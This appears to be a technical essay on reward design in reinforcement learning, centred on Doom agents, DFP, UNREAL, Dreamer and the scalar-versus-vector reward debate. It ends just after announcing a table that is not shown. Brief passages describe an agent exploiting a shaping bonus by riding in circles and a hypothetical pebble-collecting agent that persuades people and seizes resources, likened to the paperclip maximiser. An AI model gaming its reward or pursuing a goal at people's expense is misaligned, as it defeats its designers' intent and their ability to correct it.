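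Extra rewards meant to guide an agent can accidentally change its task. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a bicycle-riding agent that receives a bonus for keeping its balance and may learn to ride in circles instead of heading for its destination.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each situation a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. The agent then receives the original reward plus the discounted change in potential:

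$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *s'* is the situation after the action. To see why this is safe, add up the extra rewards over an episode of *K* steps:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^{k}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^{K}\Phi(s_K)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the potential is zero once the episode is over, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, and nothing the agent does can affect that. The same sum works from any later moment, so the value of every action changes by the same amount:

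$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The best action before shaping is still the best action after it.

Suppose a vest three rooms away is worth a reward of 1, the potential is −0.1 for each room still to cross, and there is no discounting. An agent that walks straight there collects 0.1 three times. An agent that goes forward, back, and then forward three times collects 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.3, which is also 0.3. The agent gets feedback on its first correct move but gains nothing extra from a detour. If the potential were replaced with a bonus of 0.1 for every move towards the vest and no penalty for moving away, ten round trips between two rooms would earn as much as the vest.

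Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if the designer knows nothing else about the environment, any added reward not derived from a potential may make a worse policy optimal, unless it only rescales the original reward by a positive factor. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that were not derived from a potential.

Part of the scalar reward in the 2018 Doom experiments comes close to this form. If the potential is health divided by 60, the reward's health term equals a shaping reward plus $(1-\gamma)$ times the new potential. With a discount factor of 0.99, this addition is at most 0.017 per step, while a kill is worth 1. So the health term mainly gives the agent early feedback about fireballs and health kits, and it does this through a scalar.

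Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy but doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it sooner. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that its benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates and the task's own rewards. Adding a constant to the potential can therefore change how well shaping works, even though the designer's preferences among situations stay the same. With γ = 0.99, for example, raising every potential by 100 lowers every shaping reward by 1. Moves in the right direction may then earn less than the agent's initial estimates for moves it has never tried, which affects what it explores next.

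Mannion, Devlin and Mason (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended shaping to agents whose reward is a vector with one entry per objective. Scalar and vector rewards can therefore both provide frequent feedback, so frequent feedback alone is not a reason to choose one over the other.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

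Most work on the limits of scalar rewards concerns Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience. A Markov reward can always express the task of following one particular policy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) defines this reward as +1 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 otherwise.

But many tasks allow more than one acceptable policy. Abel and colleagues studied three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the sequences of situations and actions an agent might go through. For each, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

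Their simplest example has two situations and two actions. The agent must take a different action in each situation, but it can use either action in the first. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions optimal in each situation, so it also makes it optimal to take the same action in both situations, which the task forbids. The same problem arises on a grid where the agent may move in any direction but must never change it. If the agent's situation consists only of its position, a Markov reward cannot depend on the direction in which the agent started moving.

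These failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that typically had four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found algorithms that efficiently construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. Finally, they showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

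Replacing the reward with DFP's measurements would not remove this limit. If the goal is a fixed weighted sum of changes in the measurements, the identity above turns it into a scalar reward with the same restrictions. Memory helps on the grid, because a Markov reward can penalise turning once the agent's situation includes the direction of its last move.

### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to express it. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

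- **Completeness:** for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in value, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step *t* in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(*t*) between 0 and 1.

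The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility *u* for whole histories. The fifth allows that utility to break down into a reward for each step. Bowling and colleagues proved that all five hold if and only if there are a reward *r* and a discount γ such that

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history that begins with step *t* and continues with *h*.

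The two-situation task violates the fifth axiom. Changing the first action reverses the preference between the second actions, and multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 cannot do that.

Some goals with several objectives violate independence. Suppose a designer wants as many kills as possible, provided that the average loss of health is no more than 20 points. Tactic A makes one kill and loses 20 points of health. Tactic B makes three kills and loses 40, so it exceeds the limit and A is better. Now suppose the agent combines each tactic with hiding, using the tactic half the time and hiding the other half, when it makes no kills and loses no health. A then averages half a kill. B averages one and a half kills and a loss of exactly 20 points, so it is within the limit and better than A. No scalar reward can produce this reversal, because mixing the same alternative equally into both tactics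 can never change which has the larger expected total. Bowling and colleagues make the same point with a different constrained task.

In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate draw a more negative conclusion from similar mathematics. They prove that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective tasks, risk-averse tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. A later paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), gives conditions under which such a reward can express tasks of these kinds.

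These results are consistent with Bowling and colleagues' theorem, but there is disagreement about whether a goal that breaks one of the axioms can be reasonable. A limit on average damage seems reasonable to most engineers, even though it breaks independence. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a scalar reward rules out goals whose parts nobody can compare, and recommends that designers know what they give up when they write down such a reward. For risk, Bowling and colleagues point to the remedy of including what the agent has already received in its state. An agent that should keep its total steady needs that information, and including it makes a Markov reward possible.

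### "Scalar reward is not enough" and the replies

In reply to Silver and colleagues, *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that a weighted sum can miss the best compromise. In an invented example, a hunter gets 10 for kills and 0 for health in every episode, a gatherer gets 0 and 10, and a balanced player gets 4 and 4. With any weights that add up to 1, the balanced player's weighted score is 4 and either the hunter or the gatherer has at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced player. DFP has the same limitation because it also ranks actions by a weighted sum.

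Whether this is a defect depends on what the designer wants. If only long-run averages matter, an agent that alternates between hunting and gathering averages 5 and 5, which beats the balanced player on both scores. A designer who still prefers the balanced player must care about each episode. The designer can encode that preference in a scalar reward by setting it to the smaller of the two scores at the end of the episode, which gives 0 for hunting, 0 for gathering and 4 for balanced play.

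Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe the drawbacks of this solution in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. The agent receives no reward until the end of the episode, so its reward is sparse again. In an environment with chance events, it must also keep track of its scores so far, because the best next action depends on them. They argue that an agent that needs the separate scores anyway should learn from them directly. The vector approach also lets the designer apply the goal to each episode or to average scores across episodes, whereas an agent that receives only the finished scalar cannot work with the averages.

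Some goals give one objective strict priority, so that, for example, no number of kills could make up for a lost point of health. Vamplew and colleagues note that a scalar cannot, in general, represent such an ordering. These goals violate what Bowling and colleagues call continuity.

The two sides also disagree about which approach is more general. Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as a special case of maximising reward, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover it. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a scalar is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors cover scalars but not the reverse. According to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, Sutton told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

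Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, so they doubt that a single fixed reward could account for both. This argument is weaker than the mathematical ones, because a scalar reward can depend on the animal's condition. A reward for eating could be large when the animal is hungry and small when it is full.

Vamplew and colleagues' worry about safety is more serious. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects and learns to use tools, persuade people and found a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the superintelligent machine in a well-known thought experiment, which consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They recommend separate objectives for safety and other human concerns, partly because people could then inspect the trade-offs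 and correct them.

One reader of the post by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley asked what their approach adds beyond splitting the reward into channels. They replied that a scalar covering every relevant concern is hard to write, that an agent may fail to learn the best trade-off from it, and that the agent learns nothing about rewards it isn't currently receiving. They concede that vector methods generally need more computation and are far less developed. They also acknowledge that their preferred agent still turns its predictions into one number when it acts. Like DFP, it does this itself, after learning, whereas a scalar agent receives a reward that someone has already combined into one number.

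### Building one reward from many signals

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) prefer grounded rewards, which come from measured consequences, to human judgements made before anyone has seen the results. They argue that an agent trained on such judgements cannot discover a strategy that its judges undervalue. For example, a cake recipe could be rewarded according to how the cake tasted to people who ate it, rather than an expert's guess from reading the recipe.

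The world offers many such signals, and Silver and Sutton list costs, exam results, energy consumption and heart rate among them. They concede that optimising just one of these does not seem to produce an assistant that people can steer towards whatever they want. They propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a scalar reward. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish.

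The user's feedback then trains the reward network. If the user is dissatisfied, the network changes which signals it selects or how it combines them. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, where the top level optimises user satisfaction and the agent's everyday learning optimises the measured signals. This could let a small amount of human feedback direct a large amount of learning from experience. The proposal is a sketch and has no experiment to test it.

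Like DFP's goal vector, the reward network turns many measurements into one number according to what someone wants. Unlike the goal vector, it can be nonlinear, learns from feedback, and applies to signals the agent has already received instead of to predictions. When the reward network changes, values the agent learned from the old reward may no longer be right, which is the weakness that Vamplew and colleagues emphasise. Silver and Sutton also suggest giving the agent a world model, a learned model that predicts the consequences of its actions. Their health assistant would predict the reward and how a recommendation might change the user's heart rate and sleep, and use those predictions to plan.

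## The case for a scalar goal with extra predictions

An agent can use predictions about things other than reward to plan, as in Silver and Sutton's health assistant. Nearly a decade earlier, researchers working on games had used such predictions to train a network's perception. In their agents, a single reward defines success, but the network also learns auxiliary tasks, which are extra prediction or control problems, because learning them improves the features it extracts from the image.

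People who build agents this way agree with Dosovitskiy and Koltun that a scalar reward can be a poor signal for learning perception, but they still use it to define the goal. A Direct Future Prediction (DFP) agent uses its predictions to choose actions, whereas purely auxiliary predictions are used only in training, so a designer could delete those outputs afterwards without changing how the agent plays.

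### How extra outputs train shared layers

The network in such an agent has a trunk, which is a stack of shared layers that turns the image into features, and several heads, which are small output layers that each compute one thing from those features. One head might estimate the value of each action while another predicts whether an enemy is in view. Each head has a loss that measures its errors, and training reduces a weighted sum of them:

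$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

At each update, the training algorithm computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. Each head's weights change only in response to that head's errors, while the trunk's weights change in response to both heads' errors because the trunk's gradient is the sum $g_{\text{main}} + \lambda g_{\text{aux}}$. If the agent has hardly ever found a reward, the main gradient provides little useful information, so the trunk learns its features mostly from the auxiliary task.

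The two gradients can also pull against each other. For a small step of size η, the main loss changes by roughly

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{main}} \approx -\eta\big(\|g_{\text{main}}\|^2 + \lambda\, g_{\text{main}}\cdot g_{\text{aux}}\big)$$

Suppose the trunk has just two weights and the main gradient is (3, 1), so the first term in the brackets is 9 + 1 = 10. With λ = 1 and an auxiliary gradient of (1, 2), the second term is 3 + 2 = 5, and the step reduces the main loss by 50% more than the main gradient would alone. If the auxiliary gradient is (−4, 2) instead, the second term is −10, which cancels the first, so the step doesn't reduce the main loss. Lowering λ to 0.1 would restore 90% of the reduction, while raising it to 2 would increase the main loss.

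This arithmetic covers only one step. A task that slows the agent down now may build features it needs later, and even a task that never conflicts may use up the capacity of a small trunk. Researchers need experiments to find out which auxiliary tasks help.

### Detecting enemies in Doom

*Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lample and Chaplot, 2016) describes an agent that played Doom deathmatches against the game's built-in computer opponents. The agent estimated action values from TD targets and used an LSTM to carry information from one frame to the next. Early versions fired constantly, which would hit an enemy only if one walked into the line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition didn't stop this, and with a large penalty the agents never fired at all. Lample and Chaplot reasoned that the agents could not tell accurately when an enemy was in view.

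They therefore changed the game engine to also report which kinds of object were visible in each frame. They could have used labels for health packs, weapons and ammunition, but they used only a yes-or-no label for whether an enemy was on the screen. A new head, attached to the convolutional layers, learned to predict this label while the rest of the network learned action values. The part of the network that chose actions never received the label, so the agent needed it only during training.

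After 65 hours of training, the best kill-to-death ratio was below 2.0 without the extra head and above 4.0 with it. The head reached 90% accuracy within a few hours, whereas training the whole agent took up to a week. The researchers could therefore also reject bad designs quickly, since a network that could not detect enemies was unlikely to learn to fight them.

Lample and Chaplot also tried a separate network that detected enemies and passed its predictions to the part of the agent that chose actions. This did no better than the original agent, and they concluded that sharing the convolutional layers was decisive. The yes-or-no predictions apparently helped little as an input, but learning to make them gave the shared layers features that often included the enemy's position.

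The enemy label helped even though the scalar reward was already fairly dense. Besides kills and suicides, the fighting network's reward covered picking up items, losing health and using ammunition. These shaping rewards could penalise a wasteful shot without indicating what in the image should have stopped the agent from firing.

This supervision differs from the measurements in DFP in three ways. The enemy label came from inside the game engine, whereas the game displays health and ammunition to any player. The label described the current frame regardless of what the agent did next, whereas DFP predicts what will follow each action. Seeing an enemy was also not part of the goal. The complete agent still used the prediction during play, switching to a separate navigation network when the head detected no enemy or the ammunition ran out. The comparison of kill ratios concerns only the fighting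 network.

Wu and Tian (2017), in *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*, deliberately used only game states from the agent's own side, whereas Lample and Chaplot used information about opponents. Wu and Tian's agent won 10 of its 11 games on a known map in a ViZDoom competition, so enemy labels are not essential for strong play. However, the two agents differed in too many other ways to determine how much the labels helped.

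### UNREAL: extra tasks from pixels and rewards

Few designers can rewrite the environment to supply labels. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) made their auxiliary tasks from the images and rewards that an agent already receives. Their agent, UNREAL, makes three additions to an A3C agent with an LSTM. All three learn from a memory of the latest 2,000 steps.

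The most unusual addition is pixel control. It divides the central 80 by 80 pixels of the image into a grid of 400 cells, each four pixels wide. Every cell has its own pseudo-reward, the average change in its pixels since the previous frame. For each cell and each action, the network learns how much change the agent could cause there if it cared about nothing else. It does so from TD targets:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\gamma^{k}\, r^{(c)}_{t+k} + \gamma^{n}\max_{a'} Q^{(c)}(s_{t+n},a')$$

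where $r^{(c)}$ is the pseudo-reward of cell *c*. With the 17 actions in the first-person tests, that makes 6,800 values for every frame. The agent never acts on any of them. To estimate them, though, the network has to pick up how turning sweeps the walls across the view and how walking towards an object makes it grow. Jaderberg and colleagues compare this to a baby that tries to see as much red as possible. It has to learn to move towards red objects, pull them closer or cry until its parents bring them, none of which it would learn by merely reproducing the red in the picture.

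Reward prediction is a simpler task, in which the network takes three consecutive frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of its training examples end in a non-zero reward, however rare rewards are. If one step in 100 brings a reward, rewarding moments are 50 times as common in training as in the game. A value estimate trained on such a sample would predict far too much reward. The distortion does no harm here because the prediction is used only to train the convolutional layers.

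Value replay takes stretches of recent play from memory and trains the agent's ordinary value estimate on them again, cutting them at different points so that the targets vary. It adds no new quantity to predict. It only gives the scalar return more training. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UNREAL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{A3C}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}}\sum_{c}\mathcal{L}_{Q}^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{RP}}$$

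with one term each for value replay (VR), pixel control (PC) and reward prediction (RP).

The main test was Labyrinth, a first-person platform built on the engine of the shooter *Quake III*. Its 13 levels included collecting fruit, finding a goal in a maze and tagging opponents with a laser. A3C averaged 54% of an expert human's score (median 45%), while UNREAL averaged 87% (median 92%). UNREAL also needed, on average, about a tenth as many steps of play to match A3C's best score, and on one fruit-gathering level A3C never learned at all. These averages come from the three best runs in a search over random training settings, but UNREAL was less sensitive to those settings than A3C.

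Each of the three tasks improved A3C on its own, and combinations improved it more. Reward prediction and value replay use only the scalar reward as a target, so some of the gain came from learning more from that same reward. The tenfold reduction is in the amount of play, not computation, because A3C learns from each stretch of experience once and discards it, while UNREAL reuses it.

On three maze levels, Jaderberg and colleagues compared pixel control, in which the agent learns to control changes in the pixels, with two easier tasks. Pixel control worked better than predicting the next change, which worked better than reconstructing the current image. Reconstruction sped up early learning, but the agent ended with lower scores than plain A3C. The researchers suggest that too much of the agent's training went into reconstructing irrelevant parts of the image, because rewarding objects were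 rarely in view.

### Extra targets and extra inputs

A designer who wants better perception could also give the agent perceptual information directly as input, instead of using it as a training signal. Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) did this in *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* with a DFP agent in the Battle task. Along with the image, the agent received maps of the scene showing the distance to each point, the class of object each pixel belongs to (segmentation), the boundaries between objects, and the motion between frames (optical flow). The number of frags rose by more than 20%.

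This agent still had all of DFP's measurement targets, so predicting health, ammunition and frags had not taught the network everything about the scene that was useful for fighting, even after 50 million frames.

The maps came from the game's renderer and might have contained information missing from the image. Zhou and colleagues checked this by using a second network to estimate the maps from the current and previous images, so the agent didn't need the game engine at test time. The agent still clearly beat the image-only version. Part of this gain could have come from the previous image, which the image-only agent didn't have. But across the study's tasks, optical flow, the map that depends most on the previous image, seemed to help less than segmentation and distance.

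The study also included two driving tasks in *Grand Theft Auto V*, where networks learned by copying the game's autopilot. A network with the same structure as the one that estimated the maps, but trained without the maps as targets, needed about ten times as much data to perform as well. All the agents succeeded at least 94% of the time on roads they had trained on. Their results differed clearly only in new areas, so knowledge of the scene mainly helped them to generalise.

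Huang (2024), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, found a similar benefit for agents that learn from a scalar reward. In ViZDoom deathmatches, agents given the colour image and a perfect segmentation map beat agents given only the image, both on the game map they had trained on and on unfamiliar ones. Agents given only the segmentation map did about as well as those given only the colour image. An earlier study had found only a marginal gain from segmentation. Huang attributes this to how that study processed the segmentation maps, which included converting object classes to arbitrary colours and then shrinking the picture, so that neighbouring classes blurred together.

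These results only appear to contradict Lample and Chaplot, who gained nothing by feeding enemy predictions into their agent. A single yes-or-no answer doesn't show an agent where to aim, whereas a segmentation map marks every pixel of the enemy. Extra inputs, unlike extra targets, must also be available during play. Either the game must supply them or a second network must estimate them, which took Zhou and colleagues' network about a tenth of a second per frame.

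### When extra predictions get in the way

In *Using State Predictions for Value Regularization in Curiosity Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Brunner, Fritsche and colleagues (2018) tested whether a prediction task should share its features with the agent. They added a model to A3C that predicts the features of the next frame. The agent received the model's errors as a curiosity bonus, which drew it towards situations the model couldn't yet predict. In one version the agent and the model shared their convolutional layers, and in another each had its own.

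A third version also used the predictions to check the agent's value estimates. If the value of the current situation is 0.5, the agent has just received no reward, and γ is 0.99, then the next situation should be worth 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. When the agent's value for the predicted next situation differs from this, a penalty pushes its estimates towards agreement:

$$e = V\big(\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})\big) - \frac{V\big(\phi(s_t)\big) - r_t}{\gamma}$$

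Here $\phi$ stands for the features of a situation and $\hat{\phi}$ for the predicted ones.

In two flat mazes seen from above, sharing layers helped and the consistency penalty helped further. In the larger maze, neither plain A3C nor the agent with separate layers found the goal in the time allowed. Brunner and colleagues then tested ViZDoom's My Way Home maze, with the vest at least 270 steps away. Here the agent with separate layers learned faster than the one with shared layers, and the consistency penalty didn't help. The prediction error had fallen steadily in the flat mazes but hardly at all in Doom, so there the penalty was pulling the agent's values towards bad predictions.

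The evidence for interference in the shared layers is weaker. Each result rests on three training runs, and in Doom the researchers gave the prediction losses ten times as much weight in the agent with separate layers, which may be why it learned faster. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that results from simple environments carry over to others. Lample and Chaplot's network could master enemy detection, which helped in Doom, in hours.

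### Reconstruction in Dreamer

Reconstructing the image made UNREAL's base agent worse, but it is the most important training signal in the third version of Dreamer, one of the most successful later agents (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). This version learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first agent to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* from scratch, without human examples or a prepared sequence of easier tasks.

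Dreamer learns a world model, a network that compresses each observation into a short code and predicts how the code will change after each action. It also uses the code to predict the reward, predict whether the episode will continue, and reconstruct the observation. The agent then trains on sequences of codes generated by the model, with one network choosing actions and another estimating the return that follows. The agent's only goal is to maximise a scalar return, but the world model learns to predict much more than reward.

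To find out which signal trains the code, Hafner and colleagues tested the agent on 14 tasks, once with the gradients from the reward and value predictions blocked and once with those from the reconstruction blocked. A head with a blocked gradient still learns to make its prediction from the code, but its errors no longer change the code. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction gradients. According to the preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the reward and value gradients further improved performance on some of the tasks.

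*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) reports the same experiment on the previous version, with exact figures for 55 Atari games. Scores are relative to the human world record and capped at 100% for each game.

| Version of the agent | Average score | Games better than full agent | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 25% | – | – | – |
| Reward gradients blocked | 24% | 15 | 22 | 18 |
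| Image gradients blocked | 1% | 3 | 51 | 1 |

Blocking the reward gradients made little difference overall, though it improved results in 15 games. The researchers suggest that features not tailored to past rewards may generalise better to new situations. Video Pinball, where the agent did worse than its competitors, shows the weakness of relying on image reconstruction. The ball is a single pixel, so getting it wrong barely affects the reconstruction loss, and training does little to make the model track the one object that matters.

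Reconstruction helps Dreamer even though it hurt A3C. *MuDreamer* (2024), which proposes a world model without reconstruction, explains that the reconstruction loss makes all the information in an observation pass through the model's hidden state. A3C had a small network and only needed to choose the next action, so much of that information was a burden. Dreamer practises in imagined sequences, so its hidden state must be complete enough to continue them. It also has a much larger network, with 200 million parameters in its default size.

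The ablation shows only what Dreamer depends on. MuZero, an earlier agent that also learns a model, plays Atari well even though it trains that model on rewards and values without reconstructing images. Dreamer, however, got better results on Atari with a fraction of the computation.

Dreamer's Minecraft agent also receives measurements along with the image: the character's health, hunger and breath, and counts of more than 400 kinds of item. Its model reconstructs these inputs too. The reward is +1 for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, with 0.01 added for each heart of health gained and subtracted for each heart lost. Health is therefore an input, a prediction target and part of the objective, as it is in DFP, but Dreamer's agent receives the objective as a single number. The researchers did not test whether the health reward helped.

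### Predicting written feedback

Recent work on language models offers a theory of why a reward can leave some features almost untouched. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained a model with eight billion parameters on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing. After each answer, it received a score and a written critique from a much larger model, then tried again. In one of their two methods, predicting the critique is an auxiliary task. Training maximises

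$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,\ell_{\text{feedback}}(\pi)$$

where *J* is the expected reward over both attempts and $\ell_{\text{feedback}}$ is the error in predicting the critique word by word. In the tests, the model had to answer without any critique. The other method trains the model to produce its improved second answers at the first attempt.

Song and colleagues identify two problems with learning from reward alone. The first is that success can be rare. If the untrained model succeeds with probability ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε attempts to estimate the direction of improvement reliably. On one of their puzzles, the starting model solved one problem in 1,000. The second is that even when the model succeeds, the resulting updates may all change its features in a few directions and hardly move the rest, including some that the task requires. For instance, if the few correct answers all came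 from easy puzzles, the reward would strengthen the features those puzzles need and barely affect the others. A critique of a failed answer identifies the mistake, so learning to predict the critique can train features that the reward doesn't.

The proof assumes a simplified model that learns from a fixed set of early attempts, and critiques varied enough to cover the neglected directions. The experiments measured accuracy on the first attempt after training:

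| Task | Before training | Reward only, one attempt | Reward only, two attempts | Two attempts and critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 56.7% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, because in both the model could read the critique before its second attempt. Critique prediction more than doubled accuracy on two puzzles. On Binary Matrix, nearly all the improvement came from training with a second attempt, and in mathematics the gain was about four points.

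These scores fit the theory but do not test it directly, because Song and colleagues did not measure how far the features moved. The critic was also about 30 times the size of the learner, so its comments could have given the learner information that no reward or screen display would contain. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced each critique with a statement of only whether the answer was correct, and accuracy fell. They ran this control on their other method and on reward-only training, but not on critique prediction.

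The model can also use its predictions after training, whereas UNREAL's agent cannot use its 6,800 pixel values. It can critique its own answer and use the critique to revise it. On the logic puzzles and in mathematics, this raised accuracy further for a few rounds before it levelled off.

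## Does splitting the reward into parts improve play in Doom?

If the goal is fixed and learning is perfect, predicting each part of the reward separately ranks actions the same way as predicting their weighted sum. Only experiments can therefore show whether splitting the reward helps a real network. Dosovitskiy and Koltun found a large benefit in a 2016 experiment, but in 2018 Amiranashvili and colleagues got equally good scores without separate predictions.

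### The ablation in the textured mazes

In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a method, retrain the agent and measure how much worse it plays. Dosovitskiy and Koltun did this with Direct Future Prediction (DFP) in the Battle task with randomly textured walls. They compared full DFP with versions that predicted only frags, all measurements at only the longest offset (32 steps), or only frags at that offset. The table gives the average frags at the end of an episode.

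| What the agent predicts | All six offsets | Longest offset only |
|---|---|---|
| Health, ammunition and frags | 22.6 | 17.2 |
| Frags only | 10.3 | 5.0 |

The researchers concluded that predicting several measurements makes the agent much better, even at a task scored by only one of them. They took this as evidence that a dense stream of measurements is "a better training signal than a scalar reward".

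Predicting only frags lowered the average by 12.3, more than any other change tested in these mazes. Replacing the separate expectation and action streams lowered it by 6.1, keeping only the longest offset by 5.4, and removing the current measurements from the network's inputs by 3.2.

The losses from the two cuts also add up almost exactly. Dropping health and ammunition lowers the score by 12.3 frags with six offsets and by 12.2 with one. If extra measurements and extra offsets both helped only by giving the network more numbers to learn from, we might expect the measurements to matter less when six offsets already supply many targets, but they matter about as much. This comparison rests on only four averages, but it hints that removing the measurements did something other than reduce the amount of feedback.

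### The frags-only agent had a different goal

Training DFP to predict only frags removed 12 of the network's 18 training targets. It also removed health and ammunition from the agent's objective, because DFP can rank actions only by quantities it predicts.

The second change matters because DFP predicts only 32 steps ahead, or 3.66 seconds. Suppose the character has 30 rounds left and passes a clip of ten more that it won't need for another 20 seconds. In the full agent's objective, those ten rounds are worth two thirds of a kill as soon as the character picks them up. For the frags-only agent they are worth nothing, because no kill in the next 3.66 seconds depends on them, and a detour to fetch them leaves less time for shooting. Similarly, a health kit raises the frags-only agent's score only if the character would otherwise die within those few seconds and uses the extra time to make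 a kill.

The final score, however, counts kills over a whole episode, which can last a minute. A character that ignores supplies will run out of bullets or die early. The health and ammunition terms therefore work like shaping rewards, giving the agent credit now for things that lead to kills too far ahead for its predictions to cover. An agent without these terms could do badly even if training on separate targets had not helped the full agent's network learn anything extra.

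Another experiment in the 2016 study shows how much the objective can matter. In the plain Battle maze, Dosovitskiy and Koltun gave agents trained with all three measurements a goal vector with weight only on frags. This changed the agents' goal but not their training targets.

| Goal weights during training | Frags, standard goal | Frags, frags-only goal | Ammunition left, frags-only goal | Health left, frags-only goal |
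|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at the standard values | 33.6 | 11.5 | 0.3 | −3.7 |
| Random, from 0 to 1 | 31.5 | 20.6 | 4.3 | 30.0 |
| Random, from −1 to 1 | 28.9 | 24.6 | 21.8 | 70.9 |

All three agents killed fewer monsters when they pursued nothing but kills. The first lost 66% of its frags, the second 35% and the third 15%. With the standard goal, the first agent had finished its episodes with 83 rounds and 97 points of health on average. With the frags-only goal it finished with almost no ammunition and usually dead. (Health can fall below zero when the last hit does more damage than the character has health left.)

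The first agent's result overstates the effect of the objective. Its network takes the goal vector as an input but had only ever received the standard one, so some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar input. The other two agents had trained with a wide range of weights and handled the change better.

The third agent is the best evidence that the change of objective may explain only part of the ablated agent's loss, and the missing targets the rest. It lost only 15% of its frags, while the ablated agent scored 54% below the full one. But the third agent had trained on many different goals, including ones that gave it reason to collect health and ammunition, and it still ended with plenty of both when neither counted. The ablated agent never had a reason to learn those habits. These results show that the objective alone can cause a loss as large as the one in the ablation, but not how much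 of that loss it caused.

### One reward with the same objective

A better test would keep health and ammunition in the objective but combine them with frags before training. Amiranashvili and colleagues came close to this while comparing Monte Carlo and TD targets. DFP's success did not clearly support Monte Carlo targets, because DFP also used goal vectors and separate measurements, so they created a simplified version, Q_MC, that has neither.

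Q_MC receives the current measurements as inputs, but its reward combines them into one number, with a kill worth 60 points of health or 20 rounds of ammunition. For every action, the network predicts the total of this reward over horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, and its targets are the totals that actually followed. The agent then picks the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \big[\,0.5\,Q^{(8)}(s_t,a) + 0.5\,Q^{(16)}(s_t,a) + Q^{(32)}(s_t,a)\,\big]$$

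where $Q^{(8)}$ is the prediction for the 8-step horizon, and so on. These are the same weights that DFP gives its time offsets. Q_MC also divides its network into an expectation stream and an action stream, as DFP does. The main difference is in the targets. If the character makes one kill over the next 32 steps but loses 30 points of health and five rounds, DFP's network receives three numbers for that offset, one for each measurement. Q_MC's network receives only the total, 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

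The health term matters because Q_MC skips any training example whose horizon runs past the end of the episode, so its targets never reflect the kills a character misses by dying. The agent learns to avoid damage because damage lowers its reward through the health term, which the frags-only version of DFP lacked.

The table compares the results with those of the 2016 study. The figures are average health at the end of an episode for Navigation and average frags for the two Battle tasks.

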